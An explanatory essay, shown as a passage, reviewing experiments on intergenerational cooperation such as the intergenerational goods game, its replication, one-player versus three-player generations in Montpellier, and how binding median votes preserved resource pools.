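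Large early losses could make success impossible. In the rising-loss condition, three groups missed every target, and each member lost £29. That left each player at most £11 to contribute, or £66 for the group.

With 30 groups per condition, the experiment can reliably detect only a large improvement. If 70% of groups succeed without early losses, about 95% would have to succeed with them for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The final loss was also only minutes away in every condition, so the experiment does not test whether early losses might increase cooperation more among people who face damage decades from now.

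Milinski and Innocenti attribute the failures to "extortioners", players who gave less than £20 in total and left the others to make up the shortfall. By that definition, 190 of the 540 players were extortioners, with similar numbers in each condition. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes them as a fixed type of person whom nobody can discipline.

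That goes beyond the evidence. The definition uses a player's total contribution over the whole game, so it also includes people who stopped paying once their group had no chance. First-round choices predicted total contributions only moderately (correlations of 0.53 to 0.61), so players could still change their behavior later. The early losses also hit every member equally, including those who had paid their share, so the experiment does not show how low contributors would respond to a penalty aimed at them.

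Another way to discourage waiting is to hide the deadline. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, had 41 groups in Brussels play a version of the 2008 game that made no mention of climate. For 12 groups, the game lasted exactly ten rounds. For 14 groups, it had a one-in-three chance of ending after the eighth round and after each later one. For the remaining 15, the chance was one in five from the sixth round onwards. The average length was ten rounds in all three conditions.

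Players contributed earlier when they did not know the deadline. Successful groups with an uncertain deadline reached the target by about round 8, whereas those with a fixed deadline took until the last round. But groups with an uncertain deadline did not succeed more often. The target was reached by 8 of 12 groups with a fixed deadline, 9 of 14 with moderate uncertainty and 7 of 15 with high uncertainty, and chance could easily produce these differences.

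Hiding the deadline encourages early payment but also makes it necessary. In the most uncertain condition, the game has a 36% chance of ending before round 8, so a group that plans to finish in round 8 will fail that often even if every member keeps to the plan. To be safe, it would have to raise 20 units a round for six rounds instead of 12 units a round for ten.

Uncertainty also made the burden less equal. In successful groups, the proportion of players who gave exactly the fair share fell from 44% with a fixed deadline to 19% with high uncertainty. Players in the uncertain conditions were more likely to match what the others had given in the previous round, so early contributions, whether generous or low, can lead others to give similar amounts later.

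In *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2018) simulated which strategies earn more in a game where losses can strike more than once. Waiting did well only if the simulated players knew when they had to contribute and could remove the danger by doing so. Otherwise, acting early was more successful. The people in Nottingham also faced repeated losses, but most of their groups fell behind schedule.

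### When new players take over

The experiments discussed so far kept the same people in the game from start to finish. In *Intergenerational Games with Dynamic Externalities and Climate Change Experiments*, Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues (2014) varied whether the same people stayed. Groups of three chose how many tokens to use, and a high total reduced what the group could earn in later rounds. Using seven tokens per player, or 21 per group, gave the highest earnings in the current round, but 12 per group was best over the whole game. After each round, there was a three-in-four chance of another.

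In one condition, the same three people played every round. In the other two, a new group played each round in a separate session and could read earlier groups' choices and advice. The researchers paid players in one of these two conditions only for their own round, and players in the other for their own round plus all later ones.

Four rounds from one game show how the payments differed. A player who stayed for all four earned 911, 296, 400 and 481 experimental dollars, or 2,088 in total. Suppose four people had each played one of those rounds instead. If each were paid only for their own round, the first would receive 911 and could ignore the collapse that followed. If each were also paid for later rounds, the first would receive the full 2,088 and have the same financial reason for restraint as the player who stayed.

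| Who played | What they were paid for | Average tokens per group |
|---|---|---|
| The same group throughout | All rounds | 13.56 |
| A new group each round | Their own and all later rounds | 15.28 |
| A new group each round | Their own round only | 18.00 |

Groups that stayed together came close to the best outcome, with choices settling at about 12 tokens. Replacing the players raised the average choice by 1.7 tokens, even though the financial incentive was the same. Removing the stake in later rounds raised it by another 2.7 tokens. Taken at face value, a little over 60% of the total difference comes from the lost incentive and the rest from the change of players.

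That division is only approximate because the experiment had just 15 chains of linked rounds. The overall difference between staying throughout and being paid for a single round is reliable, but the 1.7-token gap could arise by chance about one time in five. The levels at which the two conditions eventually settled still differ reliably.

Sherstyuk and colleagues think that successive players doubted whether others would show restraint. Saving is less attractive if your successors are likely to waste what you save. Players with a stake in later rounds used 0.4 tokens more, on average, than they expected the others in their group to use. The advice players left is also consistent with this explanation. Among those who gave their own long-term interest as the reason for their advice, most who stayed throughout recommended 4 tokens or fewer, while most who handed over to a new group recommended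 5 or 6.

The gap may have other causes. People who stayed together had more rounds to learn how the others behaved. Successive players also earned part of their money from sessions that had not yet happened, so this condition may have added a wait as well as a change of players.

Even players with no stake in later rounds held back, using an average of 18 tokens per group when 21 would have earned them the most. Some people will evidently give up money for strangers who come after them, but these groups went only a third of the way from the selfish level to the best one.

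### How the two effects compare

Either a wait or a change of beneficiary can lower cooperation on its own. In Kölle and Lauer's experiment, students were waiting for their own money, and a year's delay cut contributions from 48% of what they had to 23%. In the experiment by Sherstyuk and colleagues, the benefits went to people due to play in the next session. Groups with a stake in the later rounds went 64% of the way from the selfish level to the best one, compared with 33% for groups without a stake. Both changes roughly halved cooperation, but the games differ too much to show which matters more.

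The wait and the change of beneficiary call for different remedies. Postponing the cost until the benefit arrives can overcome impatience, as it did for the students who waited a year for both payments, but it gives nobody a reason to pay for a benefit that goes entirely to others. Giving people a stake in what happens to later groups provides a reason, though in this experiment they still cooperated less than groups that stayed together.

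It is still unknown how much the delay and the change of beneficiary each contributed to the collapse in the 2013 tree groups. Finding out would require a group game that varies both when the benefit arrives and who receives it, as Wade-Benzoni's experiment did for people deciding alone.

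## What happens when only later groups can benefit?

Games with successive generations existed a decade before the best-known one. In *Individual Response, Information, and Intergenerational Common Pool Problems*, Chermak and Krause (2002) had three players draw on a shared resource, each joining one round after the previous one and staying for three rounds. Many of the differences between kinds of player depended on whether the players knew their place in the sequence. For example, people with no religious affiliation held back more when they knew their place, according to a summary by Fischer, Irlenbusch and Sadrieh (2004) in *An intergenerational common pool resource experiment*.

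Fischer and colleagues tested whether people take less from a resource when strangers will inherit what remains. They recruited about 160 people around the University of Bonn, put them in groups of three and analysed the choices of 144. Each person played once, choosing how hard to exploit the resource on a scale from 1 to 8. The group earned most if all three chose 3, but selfish players would each choose 6. In one condition, every group started with the same stock. In the other two, each group inherited what the previous one had left, and the stock regrew either quickly or slowly. If everyone chose 6, the stock would grow by an eighth from one group to the next under fast growth but halve under slow growth.

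Linking players to later groups changed what they expected of others more than what they did themselves. Players with no successors took 5.3 on average and expected the others in their group to take about 4.9. Under slow growth, where restraint mattered most to the next group, players expected the others to take about 4.3 but took 5.4 themselves. They took clearly less only under fast growth, averaging 4.4. The drop in expectations under slow growth is uncertain because it was significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%.

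In both games, taking less could also benefit the current players. Chermak and Krause's players came back for later rounds, and everyone in a Bonn group earned more if they all took less. A player who took little may therefore have been thinking of the others in the group, later groups, or both.

### The intergenerational goods game

In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) designed a game in which restraint helps only later groups. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each independently takes between 0 and 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next group. If they take more, the rest disappears and later groups get nothing. After each group, there is an 80% chance that another follows; otherwise the game ends. An equal share of the 50-unit limit is 10 units, so a player who takes 10 or fewer counts as a cooperator.

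The two earlier experiments had already used a multi-generation setting, although the economist Louis Putterman called the setting very novel in an interview published by Brown University (2014). The more distinctive feature is that the five players can do little to affect one another's earnings.

Players earn exactly what they take. Five players who each take the maximum of 20 use up exactly the 100 units in the pool, so it never runs short while a group is drawing on it. A player who takes 20 therefore earns 20 whatever the other four take, and taking less always earns less. In the 2008 climate game, by contrast, a player could lose everything because the others had contributed too little. Here, players who care only about money have no reason to mind what their contemporaries do. They also cannot expect a reward from later groups, which have no way to pay them back.

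For a player who wants to leave something behind, the choices of the other four matter a great deal.

| Total taken by the other four | If the fifth player takes 10 | If the fifth player takes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Pool refills | Pool refills |
| 40 | Pool refills | Pool is lost |
| 45 | Pool is lost | Pool is lost |

If the others take 28, the fifth player can take the maximum without harming anyone. If they take 45, the fifth player can save the pool by taking 5, but taking 10 instead of the maximum is a sacrifice that does not save it. If they take more than 50, the fifth player cannot save the pool.

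If the other four players take 40 units in total, the fifth player decides the outcome and can give later players much more than he or she gives up. By taking 10 units instead of 20, the player gives up 10 units. Because there is an 80% chance of another group, later players gain 80 units on average, even if the next group takes everything. If every later group takes exactly 50, later players gain 200 units on average.

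### When restraint is efficient

Restraint is efficient if it raises the total earnings of all the groups together. Let *T* be the number of units a group may take without destroying the pool, and let δ be the chance that another group follows. The first group is certain to play, the second plays with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. The expected number of groups is

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 1/0.2 = 5.

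If every group takes *T* units, expected total earnings are *T*/(1 − δ), which comes to 50 × 5 = 250. If the first group takes everything, the total is 100. Restraint is therefore efficient whenever

*T*/(1 − δ) > 100.

With a limit of 50, this holds as long as the chance of another group is above one half. But the first group gets none of the extra 150 units. Its members earn 50 units in total if they stay at the limit and 100 if they ignore it.

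### How 20 pools ran out

Hauser and colleagues recruited US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks. Participants received $0.50 for taking part and could earn up to $1 more in the game. If 20 units earned the full dollar, taking the equal share of 10 instead of 20 cost a player 50 cents.

People had to pass a test of the rules before they could play. One question asked whether the pool would refill if five players took 8, 9, 10, 12 and 17 units (it would not, because the total is 56). After making their choice, they also had to pass a test on a more complicated version of the game. The researchers added this second test to make the people in different conditions comparable. About 54% passed both tests, and the analysis leaves out everyone else. The players in the analysis were therefore better than the average recruit at following instructions,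 which makes it less likely that they emptied the pools because they misunderstood the rules. It also means the results describe only a selected half of the people who signed up.

The researchers started 20 pools in the unregulated version, where each player chose how much to take. The following history comes from the published totals and the lengths of the games.

| Group | Games that lasted this long | Groups with a full pool | Groups that took 50 or fewer |
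|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Second | 18 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Fourth | 13 | 0 | – |

Sixteen of the 20 first groups exceeded the limit, and no full pool reached the fourth group. The paper's main text counts only the games that continued to a second group, so it reports that four of 18 first groups stayed within the limit. Hauser and colleagues report that 6.3% of all groups (six of 96) sustained the pool, but that figure includes 70 groups that had no choice because the pool was already empty. Of the 26 groups that had a choice, six (23%) stayed within the limit.

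About 88 of the 130 players in those 26 groups (68%) cooperated by taking 10 units or fewer, even though taking 20 would have earned them more and the people they were saving the pool for were strangers who could never repay them. Cooperation was no lower in later groups that inherited a full pool, where about 22 of 30 players cooperated, compared with 66 of 100 in the first groups. Thirty players are too few to show that cooperation rose.

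The average player took 11.5 units, so the average group took about 57, only seven over the limit. In Sherstyuk and colleagues' experiment, groups with no stake in later rounds moved a third of the way from the selfish level to the best one. Players in the intergenerational goods game moved about 85% of the way, but they still lost all 20 pools because taking 57 units harms later groups as much as taking 100.

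The players also earned less in total than if they had ignored the future. They took about 1,490 units, while the 20 first groups alone would have earned 2,000 by emptying their pools. If all 96 groups had taken exactly 50, they would have earned 4,800. A group that takes 57 units leaves 43 that nobody will receive. The near misses in the 2008 climate game were wasteful in the same way.

### Why 68% cooperation was not enough

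If each of five players independently has a 68% chance of being a cooperator, the chance that all five are cooperators is

0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15.

About 15% of groups would consist entirely of cooperators. Another 66% would contain one or two players who took more than 10 units, and only 19% would have a majority of such players. This fits the observation by Hauser and colleagues that a minority was responsible in most of the groups that exhausted their pool. Given the overall average, the players who took more than their share must have taken a lot more, at least 14.6 units each on average.

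The 15% figure is more of a minimum than a forecast, because a group can succeed without being made up entirely of cooperators. Five cooperators always stay within the limit, but so does a group in which four people take 7 units each and the fifth takes 20.

Luck also affects who ends up together. Hauser and colleagues give the example of ten people, five of whom would take 10 units and five of whom would take 20. If all five cooperators land in the same group, one pool survives. Any other way of dividing these ten people into two groups destroys both pools. The expected number of successes among the 20 first groups was three, but even with a true success rate of 15%, four or more groups would succeed about a third of the time. The four observed successes are therefore compatible with the simple calculation, and we can't tell from them whether cooperators made up for greedier players.

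The pool must also survive one group after another. At a success rate of 20% to 25% per group, the chance of three successes in a row is about 1%. For the pool to have an even chance of reaching a fourth group, each group would have to succeed about 79% of the time. If one player taking too much made a group fail, reaching that rate would require about 95% of players to be cooperators, and even a fairly generous population could fall well short.

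### The replication

In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments the two journals had published between 2010 and 2015. To repeat *Cooperating with the future*, they recruited 110 new people on Mechanical Turk and used the original software and a plan the original researchers had approved. They compared unregulated groups with groups under median voting, in which the middle of the five proposals binds everyone.

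The replication succeeded. The difference between the two conditions, expressed as a correlation, was 0.83, compared with 0.82 in the original. A correlation of 1 would mean that every voting group saved its pool and every unregulated group lost it. Only 13 of the 21 experiments replicated, and the effects in those 13 averaged about three quarters of their original size. People betting on the outcomes beforehand had given this experiment a 96% chance of replicating, the highest of the 21.

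The replication involved 22 groups. If 11 played in each condition, the reported correlation is exactly what would result from all 11 voting groups and two of the 11 unregulated groups staying within the limit. Two in 11 (18%) is close to the original four in 20 (20%). Together, the two experiments would give six successes among 31 unregulated first groups, or 19%, with a 95% interval from roughly 7% to 38%. The finding that most groups fail when everyone chooses freely is therefore fairly secure for this kind of participant and these sums of money.

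Camerer and colleagues tested only first groups, so they did not repeat the later part of the experiment, in which the few surviving pools ran out. If later groups failed as often as these first groups, the pools would run out in the same way. But a replication with later groups could have shown whether people behave differently when they know their predecessors left them a full pool. The entry for *Cooperating with the future* in FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists no others.

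### What the game does not test

Hauser and colleagues call δ a discount factor and use it to represent how much the present generation values the next. In a formula, an 80% chance that the next group exists has the same effect as a group that is certain to exist but whose earnings count for 80% as much. The two may feel quite different to players, who face a risk that nobody will follow, not a certain benefit to somebody in 30 years. The researchers acknowledge in their supplement that the rule may miss important parts of the psychology of discounting.

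Lowering δ mainly reduces the number of people who could benefit. On average, four more groups follow a group when δ is 0.8, but only 1.5 when it is 0.6. If there is a next group, it benefits just as soon. The researchers tried lower values of δ only in games with binding votes, so the experiment does not show how players choosing freely would react to a smaller chance of successors. They also did not compare a short wait with a long one, so the results add little to the evidence on delay from Kölle and Lauer's experiment, in which players waited a year for their own money.

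The stakes were also small. Earlier studies found similar levels of generosity on Mechanical Turk and in laboratories where the stakes were about ten times higher, which offers some reassurance about using an online sample. But players in those studies could affect one another's earnings directly, and the results do not show how much people would give up for later groups if restraint cost them $50 instead of 50 cents.

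Real generations differ from these groups in other ways that could raise or lower cooperation. Hauser and colleagues mention that future people will include our relatives, which might make us more generous, and that they will probably be richer and have better technology, which might make us less so. Generations also overlap, so parents and children can bargain. Everyone in the game knew exactly how much the group could take without exhausting the pool. People who are unsure of the limit might leave a safety margin, or might persuade themselves that taking a little more will do no harm.

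The experiment also had no matching condition in which restraint helped the players' own group, so the collapse cannot show that people care less about later groups than about their contemporaries. If 68% of players also cooperated in a game that benefited the people playing it, and one greedy player could still ruin the result, most of those groups would fail too. A group of five can destroy the pool because its members don't care about the future, because they don't trust one another, or because one person takes too much while the other four show restraint. A version with one player per generation rules out the last two explanations, since that player alone decides whether the next one inherits a full pool.

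## Do people neglect the future, or distrust one another?

In the intergenerational goods game, a player who doesn't care about later groups and a player who doesn't trust the other four to hold back may both take the maximum of 20 units. Letting each decide alone would tell them apart, because only the first would still empty the pool.

### Two kinds of conflict

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, drew a similar distinction for climate change. A conflict among contemporaries, such as one between countries polluting a shared atmosphere, is an ordinary social dilemma. All the countries would gain from a solution, so they have a reason to agree on penalties for polluters. They also deal with one another on trade and security, so a country that breaks its promises could lose out in those areas.

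Gardiner contrasts this with what he calls the pure intergenerational problem, in which generations follow one another without overlapping. Every generation except the first would prefer that all of them restrict pollution. The first would give up the benefits of polluting without gaining from any earlier generation's restraint. But each generation, once it has the power to decide, does better by polluting.

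He considers this problem harder for two reasons. The first generation has no selfish reason to hold back from polluting, and if it pollutes, later generations have no reason to hold back either. The generations also never meet, so they cannot bargain or set up penalties. A later philosophical paper, *Why we need future generations*, argues that generations can repay one another directly, but players in the intergenerational goods game have no way to do so.

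A group of five in that game faces both problems at once, because its members must divide among themselves a sacrifice that benefits only later generations. With one player per generation, the only question is whether that player will sacrifice for later generations.

### One decision maker or three

*Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026) compared these two situations at public science events in Montpellier. The pool refilled by the same rule as in the five-player game, but it held 60 units and the limit was 30. In one version, a single player decided for each generation and could take up to 60 units. In the other, three players decided at the same time, without communicating, and each could take up to 20.

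A unit was worth €0.15 to a lone player and €0.45 to a member of a group of three, so a player in either version could earn at most €9 and would give up €4.50 by taking half the maximum.

The game lasted five generations. Participants chose one amount for the first generation, another for the second to fourth (assuming the pool had survived), and a third for the last, which had no successors. A computer then assigned each person a position and calculated the payment.

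| | One player per generation | Three players per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators, first generation | 97.8% | 69.9% |
| Cooperators, second to fourth generations | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| Took half or less, last generation | 65% | 63% |
| Expected generations with a full pool, out of five | 4.7 | 1.7 |

In the first generation, 134 of 137 lone players (98%) cooperated, compared with 86 of 123 players (70%) in groups of three. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. The rate in groups of three was close to the 68% in the original five-player game.

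The last row of the table comes from a calculation. The first generation always has a full pool, and each later one has it only if every earlier generation succeeded. If *s* is the chance that the first generation succeeds and *r* the chance for each of the next three, the expected number of generations with a full pool is

1 + *s*(1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³).

For lone players, *s* is 0.978 and *r* is 0.964, which gives 4.7. For groups of three, Bayle and colleagues cubed the individual rates because they assumed that all three members had to cooperate.

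Bayle and colleagues' figures for groups are inconsistent. They put the first generation's chance of success at 0.397, which is the cube of 0.735, the cooperation rate used in their appendix. Elsewhere they report a rate of 0.699, whose cube is 0.34. The appendix also uses 0.795 where they otherwise report 0.764. Using the rates reported elsewhere gives an expected 1.6 generations instead of 1.7, which doesn't change the conclusion.

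A discrepancy in the number of participants could matter more. The description of the method gives 371 people, but the main results cover 260 (137 lone players and 123 in groups). The 371 is probably not a typing error, because the paper reports an average age and proportion of men for that number of people. Bayle and colleagues do not explain the difference of 111 people, so readers cannot judge whether leaving them out affected the results.

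The pool ran out much sooner in groups mainly because people behaved differently when two others were also deciding. Three players can also lose the pool more easily than one, because any of them might take too much, but this accounts for little of the difference. If people in groups had cooperated as often as lone players did, the same calculation would give 4.2 generations.

Some players made up for greedier ones. Bayle and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences of generations by drawing at random from the participants' choices. About 52% of the first generations of three stayed within the limit, well above the 34% expected if all three had to cooperate. The pool lasted 2.2 generations on average in these simulations, compared with 4.7 for lone players.

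### How doubt can cancel concern

Bayle and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which restraint depends on both concern for the future and confidence in the other players. It has three quantities:

- β is the weight a player gives to the next generation's welfare, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as the present generation's).
- *p* is the player's belief, from 0 to 1, that the others will restrain themselves and the pool will survive.
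- *z* is the amount the player can take without pushing the group over the limit, given what he or she expects the others to take.

If a player expects the other two to take 20 units between them, *z* is 10; if the player expects them to take 29, *z* is 1. The player can either take *z* and try to save the pool, or take 20 and give up on saving it.

In the model, every later generation takes 30 units if the pool survives. The player values the next generation's 30 units at 30β*p*, those of the generation after that at 30(β*p*)², and so on. Added up over an endless series of generations, this comes to 30β*p*/(1 − β*p*). (The experiment had only five generations, but this makes almost no difference to the first one's choice.) Restraint is worthwhile when

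*z* + 30β*p*/(1 − β*p*) ≥ 20,

which simplifies to

β·*p* ≥ (20 − *z*)/(50 − *z*).

When *z* is 10, the right-hand side is 10/40, or 0.25. When *z* is 1, it is 19/49, or about 0.39, because the player has to give up nearly everything. A lone player has no other players to distrust but needs a β of at least 0.5. This is higher because a lone player gives up as much through restraint as a group member does, but benefits one successor at a time instead of three.

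The table shows how confident people with different levels of concern would have to be.

| Concern for the future (β) | Choice when alone | Lowest *p* for taking 10 in a group | Lowest *p* for taking 1 in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Takes everything | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | Saves the pool | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | Saves the pool | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Someone with a β of 0.8 would readily save the pool when alone. In a group, if that person could take 10 units but put *p* at only 0.3, β·*p* would be 0.24, just under the required 0.25. The person would therefore take 20, as would someone who did not care at all.

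Pessimism also does more damage when the others seem greedier, because it leaves the player less to take and makes a rescue look less likely. In one version of the model, *p* equals *z*/10 when *z* is below 10. A player who expects the others to take 25 units then has *z* = 5 and *p* = 0.5, and needs a β of at least 0.67. If the player expects them to take 29, *p* falls to 0.1 and even a β of 1 is not enough.

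We can use the model to see why Bayle and colleagues blame people's beliefs about one another. If nearly all lone players saved the pool, nearly all must have had a β of at least 0.5. People in the two versions should have had similar values of β, so most group members would have cooperated if they had been reasonably confident in one another. By this reasoning, those who could have saved the pool by taking 10 but took 20 must have put *p* below 0.5.

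But someone who cares little about future generations, with a β of 0.2 for example, would take 20 instead of 10 even if certain that the others would hold back. Binding votes, one possible remedy for distrust, therefore work only if enough voters want to leave something behind.

Gardiner warned against treating conflicts among people alive now as the same problem as their neglect of later generations. If governments represent only their present citizens, they may agree on emission cuts that suit those citizens but do far too little for later generations. Evidence that a generation has solved the first problem therefore doesn't show that it has solved the second. He also suspected that people find it convenient to dwell on conflicts among themselves because this distracts from what they owe later generations.

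### Does the gap measure distrust?

Bayle and colleagues did not ask participants what they expected the others to do, so they could not test the model's main explanation directly. They cite international research on honesty as evidence that people overestimate how selfish others are. But they also suggest that some players may have taken too much because they assumed the others would save the pool anyway. Those players would have trusted the others too much, and reassuring them could make them take more.

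Some choices fit this second explanation better. Players who took more than 10 units often took about 15, not the maximum of 20. Anyone convinced that the pool was lost had no financial reason to stop at 15, but someone who thought the others would take very little might have hoped 15 was safe.

Fischer and colleagues and Sherstyuk and colleagues asked players what they expected others to take. In both experiments, players linked to later groups took more, on average, than they expected the others to take. These were different games, but the results make it risky to assume that everyone who takes too much is pessimistic about the others.

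A smaller result in Montpellier supports the idea that expectations matter. In the three-player version, 86 people cooperated when deciding for the first generation, and 94 when deciding for a generation that had inherited a full pool. Knowing that earlier players had held back may have made people more hopeful that their own group would too. It may also have made them feel obliged to pass on what they had received, which would not depend on trusting their contemporaries.

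When choosing for the last generation, about two thirds of participants still took half the maximum or less. Their restraint could not have helped a later generation, so the 97.8% among lone players does not measure concern for the future.

A better indication is how much more often people held back when they had successors. Lone players held back about 33 percentage points more often in the first generation than in the last, which had no successors. In groups of three, the difference from the last generation was about 7 points for the first generation and 13 for the middle ones. The larger difference among lone players fits the idea that the presence of others weakens concern for the future, but the results also suggest that many participants held back for other reasons.

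In the first generation, 62% of lone players took fewer than 30 units, although the pool would have refilled just as fully if they had taken 30, so they gave up money without helping anyone. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and others may have disliked using up a resource or cared little about the payment, which averaged €2.58. The organizers noticed that some visitors were reluctant to accept any money. Confusion does not explain the gap between the lone and group versions, because the gap also appeared among people who made no mistakes in the comprehension questions. In the first generation, 98.5% of these lone players cooperated, compared with 75% of those in groups.

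Visitors to a science festival may also be unusually concerned about the environment, as Bayle and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the four sessions, held during a festival with an ocean theme, supplied 76 of the 137 lone players but only 31 of the 123 people in groups. The final session supplied 62 of the group players and no lone players. The lone and group players may therefore have differed from the start, although scores on two environmental questionnaires did not predict how much people took.

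Other experiments confirm that many people will make sacrifices for those who come after them, but they don't show that nearly everyone will. In *Inter-Generational Thoughtfulness in a Dynamic Public Good Experiment*, Spiller and Bolle (2016) had groups of four choose between a clean investment and a more profitable one that built up pollution. The groups cooperated more when another group would inherit their pollution in a later session. In *Other-regarding behavior under collective action* (Sherstyuk, Tarui and colleagues, 2014), players often gave up some earnings to avoid harming the players who followed them.

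*Forward-looking belief elicitation enhances intergenerational beneficence* (Bosetti, Dennig and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger online experiment with 1,378 people, in which successive players decided whether to contribute for those who came later. Only 46% contributed by default, but more did when the researchers first asked them to predict what later generations would do. The rules and payments differed from those in Montpellier, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the lower figure is still a reason not to treat 97.8% as typical.

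### Lone players can fail too

In *Sustainability as a dynamic game*, Buechel, Dubois and colleagues (2025) compared how well single players and groups of four managed a resource. They recruited 282 people online through Prolific. The single players decided alone and kept all the future benefits, so they had nobody to distrust and no successors to neglect.

Each player began with 100 points. In every round, players put some of their points into a special account and kept the rest as earnings. If they contributed at least half of their points on average, everyone received the same number again in the next round. If they contributed less, the next amount fell in proportion and never recovered. For example, an average contribution of 25 points out of 100 left each player with 50 for the next round. After every round, the game had a 65% chance of continuing.

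A lone player who always contributes half earns 50 points a round for an average of about 2.86 rounds, or 143 points in all. One who contributes nothing gets 100 points immediately and nothing afterwards. Even a selfish player therefore earns more, on average, by contributing half.

In a group of four, a selfish player does better by not contributing. Suppose the other three always contribute half. If the fourth player contributes nothing in the first round, he or she gains 50 points immediately. Everyone's next allocation falls from 100 to 75, which reduces the fourth player's expected later earnings by only about 23 points, even if he or she contributes half from then on. The other three each lose the same amount.

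| | One player | Four players |
|---|---|---|
| Met the requirement in an average round | 67% | 37% |
| Met it in all of the first five rounds | 33.9% | 10.8% |
| Points per player after five rounds, starting from 100 | 65 | 47 |

People did much better playing alone than in groups, but lone players still failed to sustain their points through five rounds in about two thirds of their games. The difference was clearest in the first round of the first game, when 23 of 30 lone players met the requirement, compared with 4 of 31 groups.

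Lone players rarely failed by taking everything at once. Only about 3% of their contributions were at or near zero, and the average was 48% of their points, close to the 50% they needed. But about half their contributions were not close to 50%, and practice did not significantly improve this. Some players contributed more than half, which earned them nothing extra, and others contributed less, which permanently reduced their later allocations. The risk that the game might end could have led cautious players to contribute slightly less, but it gave nobody a reason to contribute more than half.

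Across all versions of the game, people who scored higher on a reasoning test more often contributed about the right amount. Each additional correct answer out of 12 was associated with an increase of about 3 percentage points in the chance of doing so. Some failures were therefore probably miscalculations.

Buechel and colleagues found that in groups of four, people who scored higher on agreeableness, a trait that includes trust and altruism, contributed more. They found no such effect among people who played alone. Trust could explain this difference, but the agreeableness score does not separate trust from generosity. Free-riding was also profitable in these groups, so a low contribution could reflect self-interest as easily as distrust.

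The lone players in Montpellier had an easier task. They only had to limit themselves to 30 units, and they made one choice for each position instead of managing a changing stock over several rounds. Real decisions about the future are usually more like managing a changing stock, so people may fail at them even when they care about the outcome and trust everyone involved.

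## Can voting or punishment protect later groups?

Most players in the intergenerational goods game limited what they took, but a minority who took too much usually emptied the pool. Experimenters have tried to restrain that minority by letting each group vote on how much its members may take, or by letting players fine one another.

### Why a selfish player votes for the maximum

Hauser and colleagues used a rule called median voting. Each of the five players proposes an amount from 0 to 20 units, and every player receives the middle proposal. If the proposals are 6, 10, 10, 20 and 20, everyone receives 10, the group takes 50 and the pool refills. If one of the players who proposed 10 switches to 20, everyone receives 20 and the pool is lost.

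In an ordinary public goods game, a vote like this works even if everyone is selfish. Everyone must contribute the same amount, so nobody can free-ride, and a selfish voter chooses full contributions because that leaves each player with more money.

The intergenerational game differs because the people who gain from restraint cannot vote. A selfish player earns the amount in the middle proposal, and proposing 20 can only raise that amount or leave it unchanged. Five selfish players would therefore vote to empty the pool, and voting can preserve it only if at least three players want to.

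Those three risk less than they would if everyone chose freely. Hauser and colleagues consider a conditional cooperator who cares about later groups but does not want to make a pointless sacrifice. This player holds back under free choice only if all four others seem likely to do the same, but under a vote two others are enough. Someone who proposes 10 and is outvoted also loses no money, because everyone then receives the higher amount.

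This means that people give up little, on average, by voting for restraint. Someone who chooses alone and takes 10 units instead of 20 always gives up 10 units, but a voter who proposes 10 instead of 20 gives up something only if the other four are split two against two. If 88% of players propose 10 and the rest propose 20, that happens about 7% of the time, so the voter gives up less than one unit on average. Some people may therefore vote for a sacrifice that they would not make alone. Later groups benefit just as much, but the votes are a poor measure of how much people are willing to give up.

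### What happened when votes were binding

Hauser and colleagues started 20 pools under median voting, with the same 50-unit limit and 80% chance of another group as in the free-choice version. All 20 pools survived until their games ended, across 74 groups in total, and the longest game ran for 12 generations. The share of cooperators was 88%, compared with 68% under free choice. Voters proposed an average of 9.2 units, while free choosers took an average of 11.5.

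Four conditions made restraint harder to justify. In two of them, a next group was less likely to exist, and in the other two, a lower limit meant that each player had to give up more.

| How the group decides | Chance of another group | Limit for the group | Equal share | Groups that kept the pool going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 80% | 50 | 10 | 6% |
| Binding vote | 80% | 50 | 10 | 100% |
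| Binding vote | 70% | 50 | 10 | 94% |
| Binding vote | 60% | 50 | 10 | 89% |
| Binding vote | 80% | 40 | 8 | 81% |
| Binding vote | 80% | 30 | 6 | 71% |

(One regression table in the supplement swaps the last two percentages, but only the order shown here fits the number of groups in each condition.)

On average, cutting the chance of another group by 10 percentage points lowered the success rate by 4.6 points. Cutting the limit by 10 units lowered it by 14.6 points. Both effects are small compared with the difference between voting and free choice. With a limit of 30, a majority had to vote to give up 14 of their possible 20 units, or 70 cents out of a dollar, and a majority did so in at least 19 of the 20 first groups.

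These percentages, like the 6% for free choice, count groups that inherited an empty pool as failures, so they overstate how often voters took too much.

### Outvoting the minority and changing people's choices

Voting could have saved the pools in two ways. It stops a minority from depleting a pool, and it may lead more people to choose restraint. To see how much each could contribute, suppose every player is either a cooperator, who takes or proposes 10 units, or a defector, who takes or proposes 20. Let *c* be the share of cooperators.

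With free choice, all five players must cooperate, which happens with probability *c*⁵. With a binding vote, three, four or five cooperators are enough, so the probability is

10*c*³(1 − *c*)² + 5*c*⁴(1 − *c*) + *c*⁵.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three of the five players cooperate, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four.

| | 68% cooperators | 88% cooperators |
|---|---|---|
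| Five free choices | 15% | 53% |
| A vote that binds all five | 81% | 99% |

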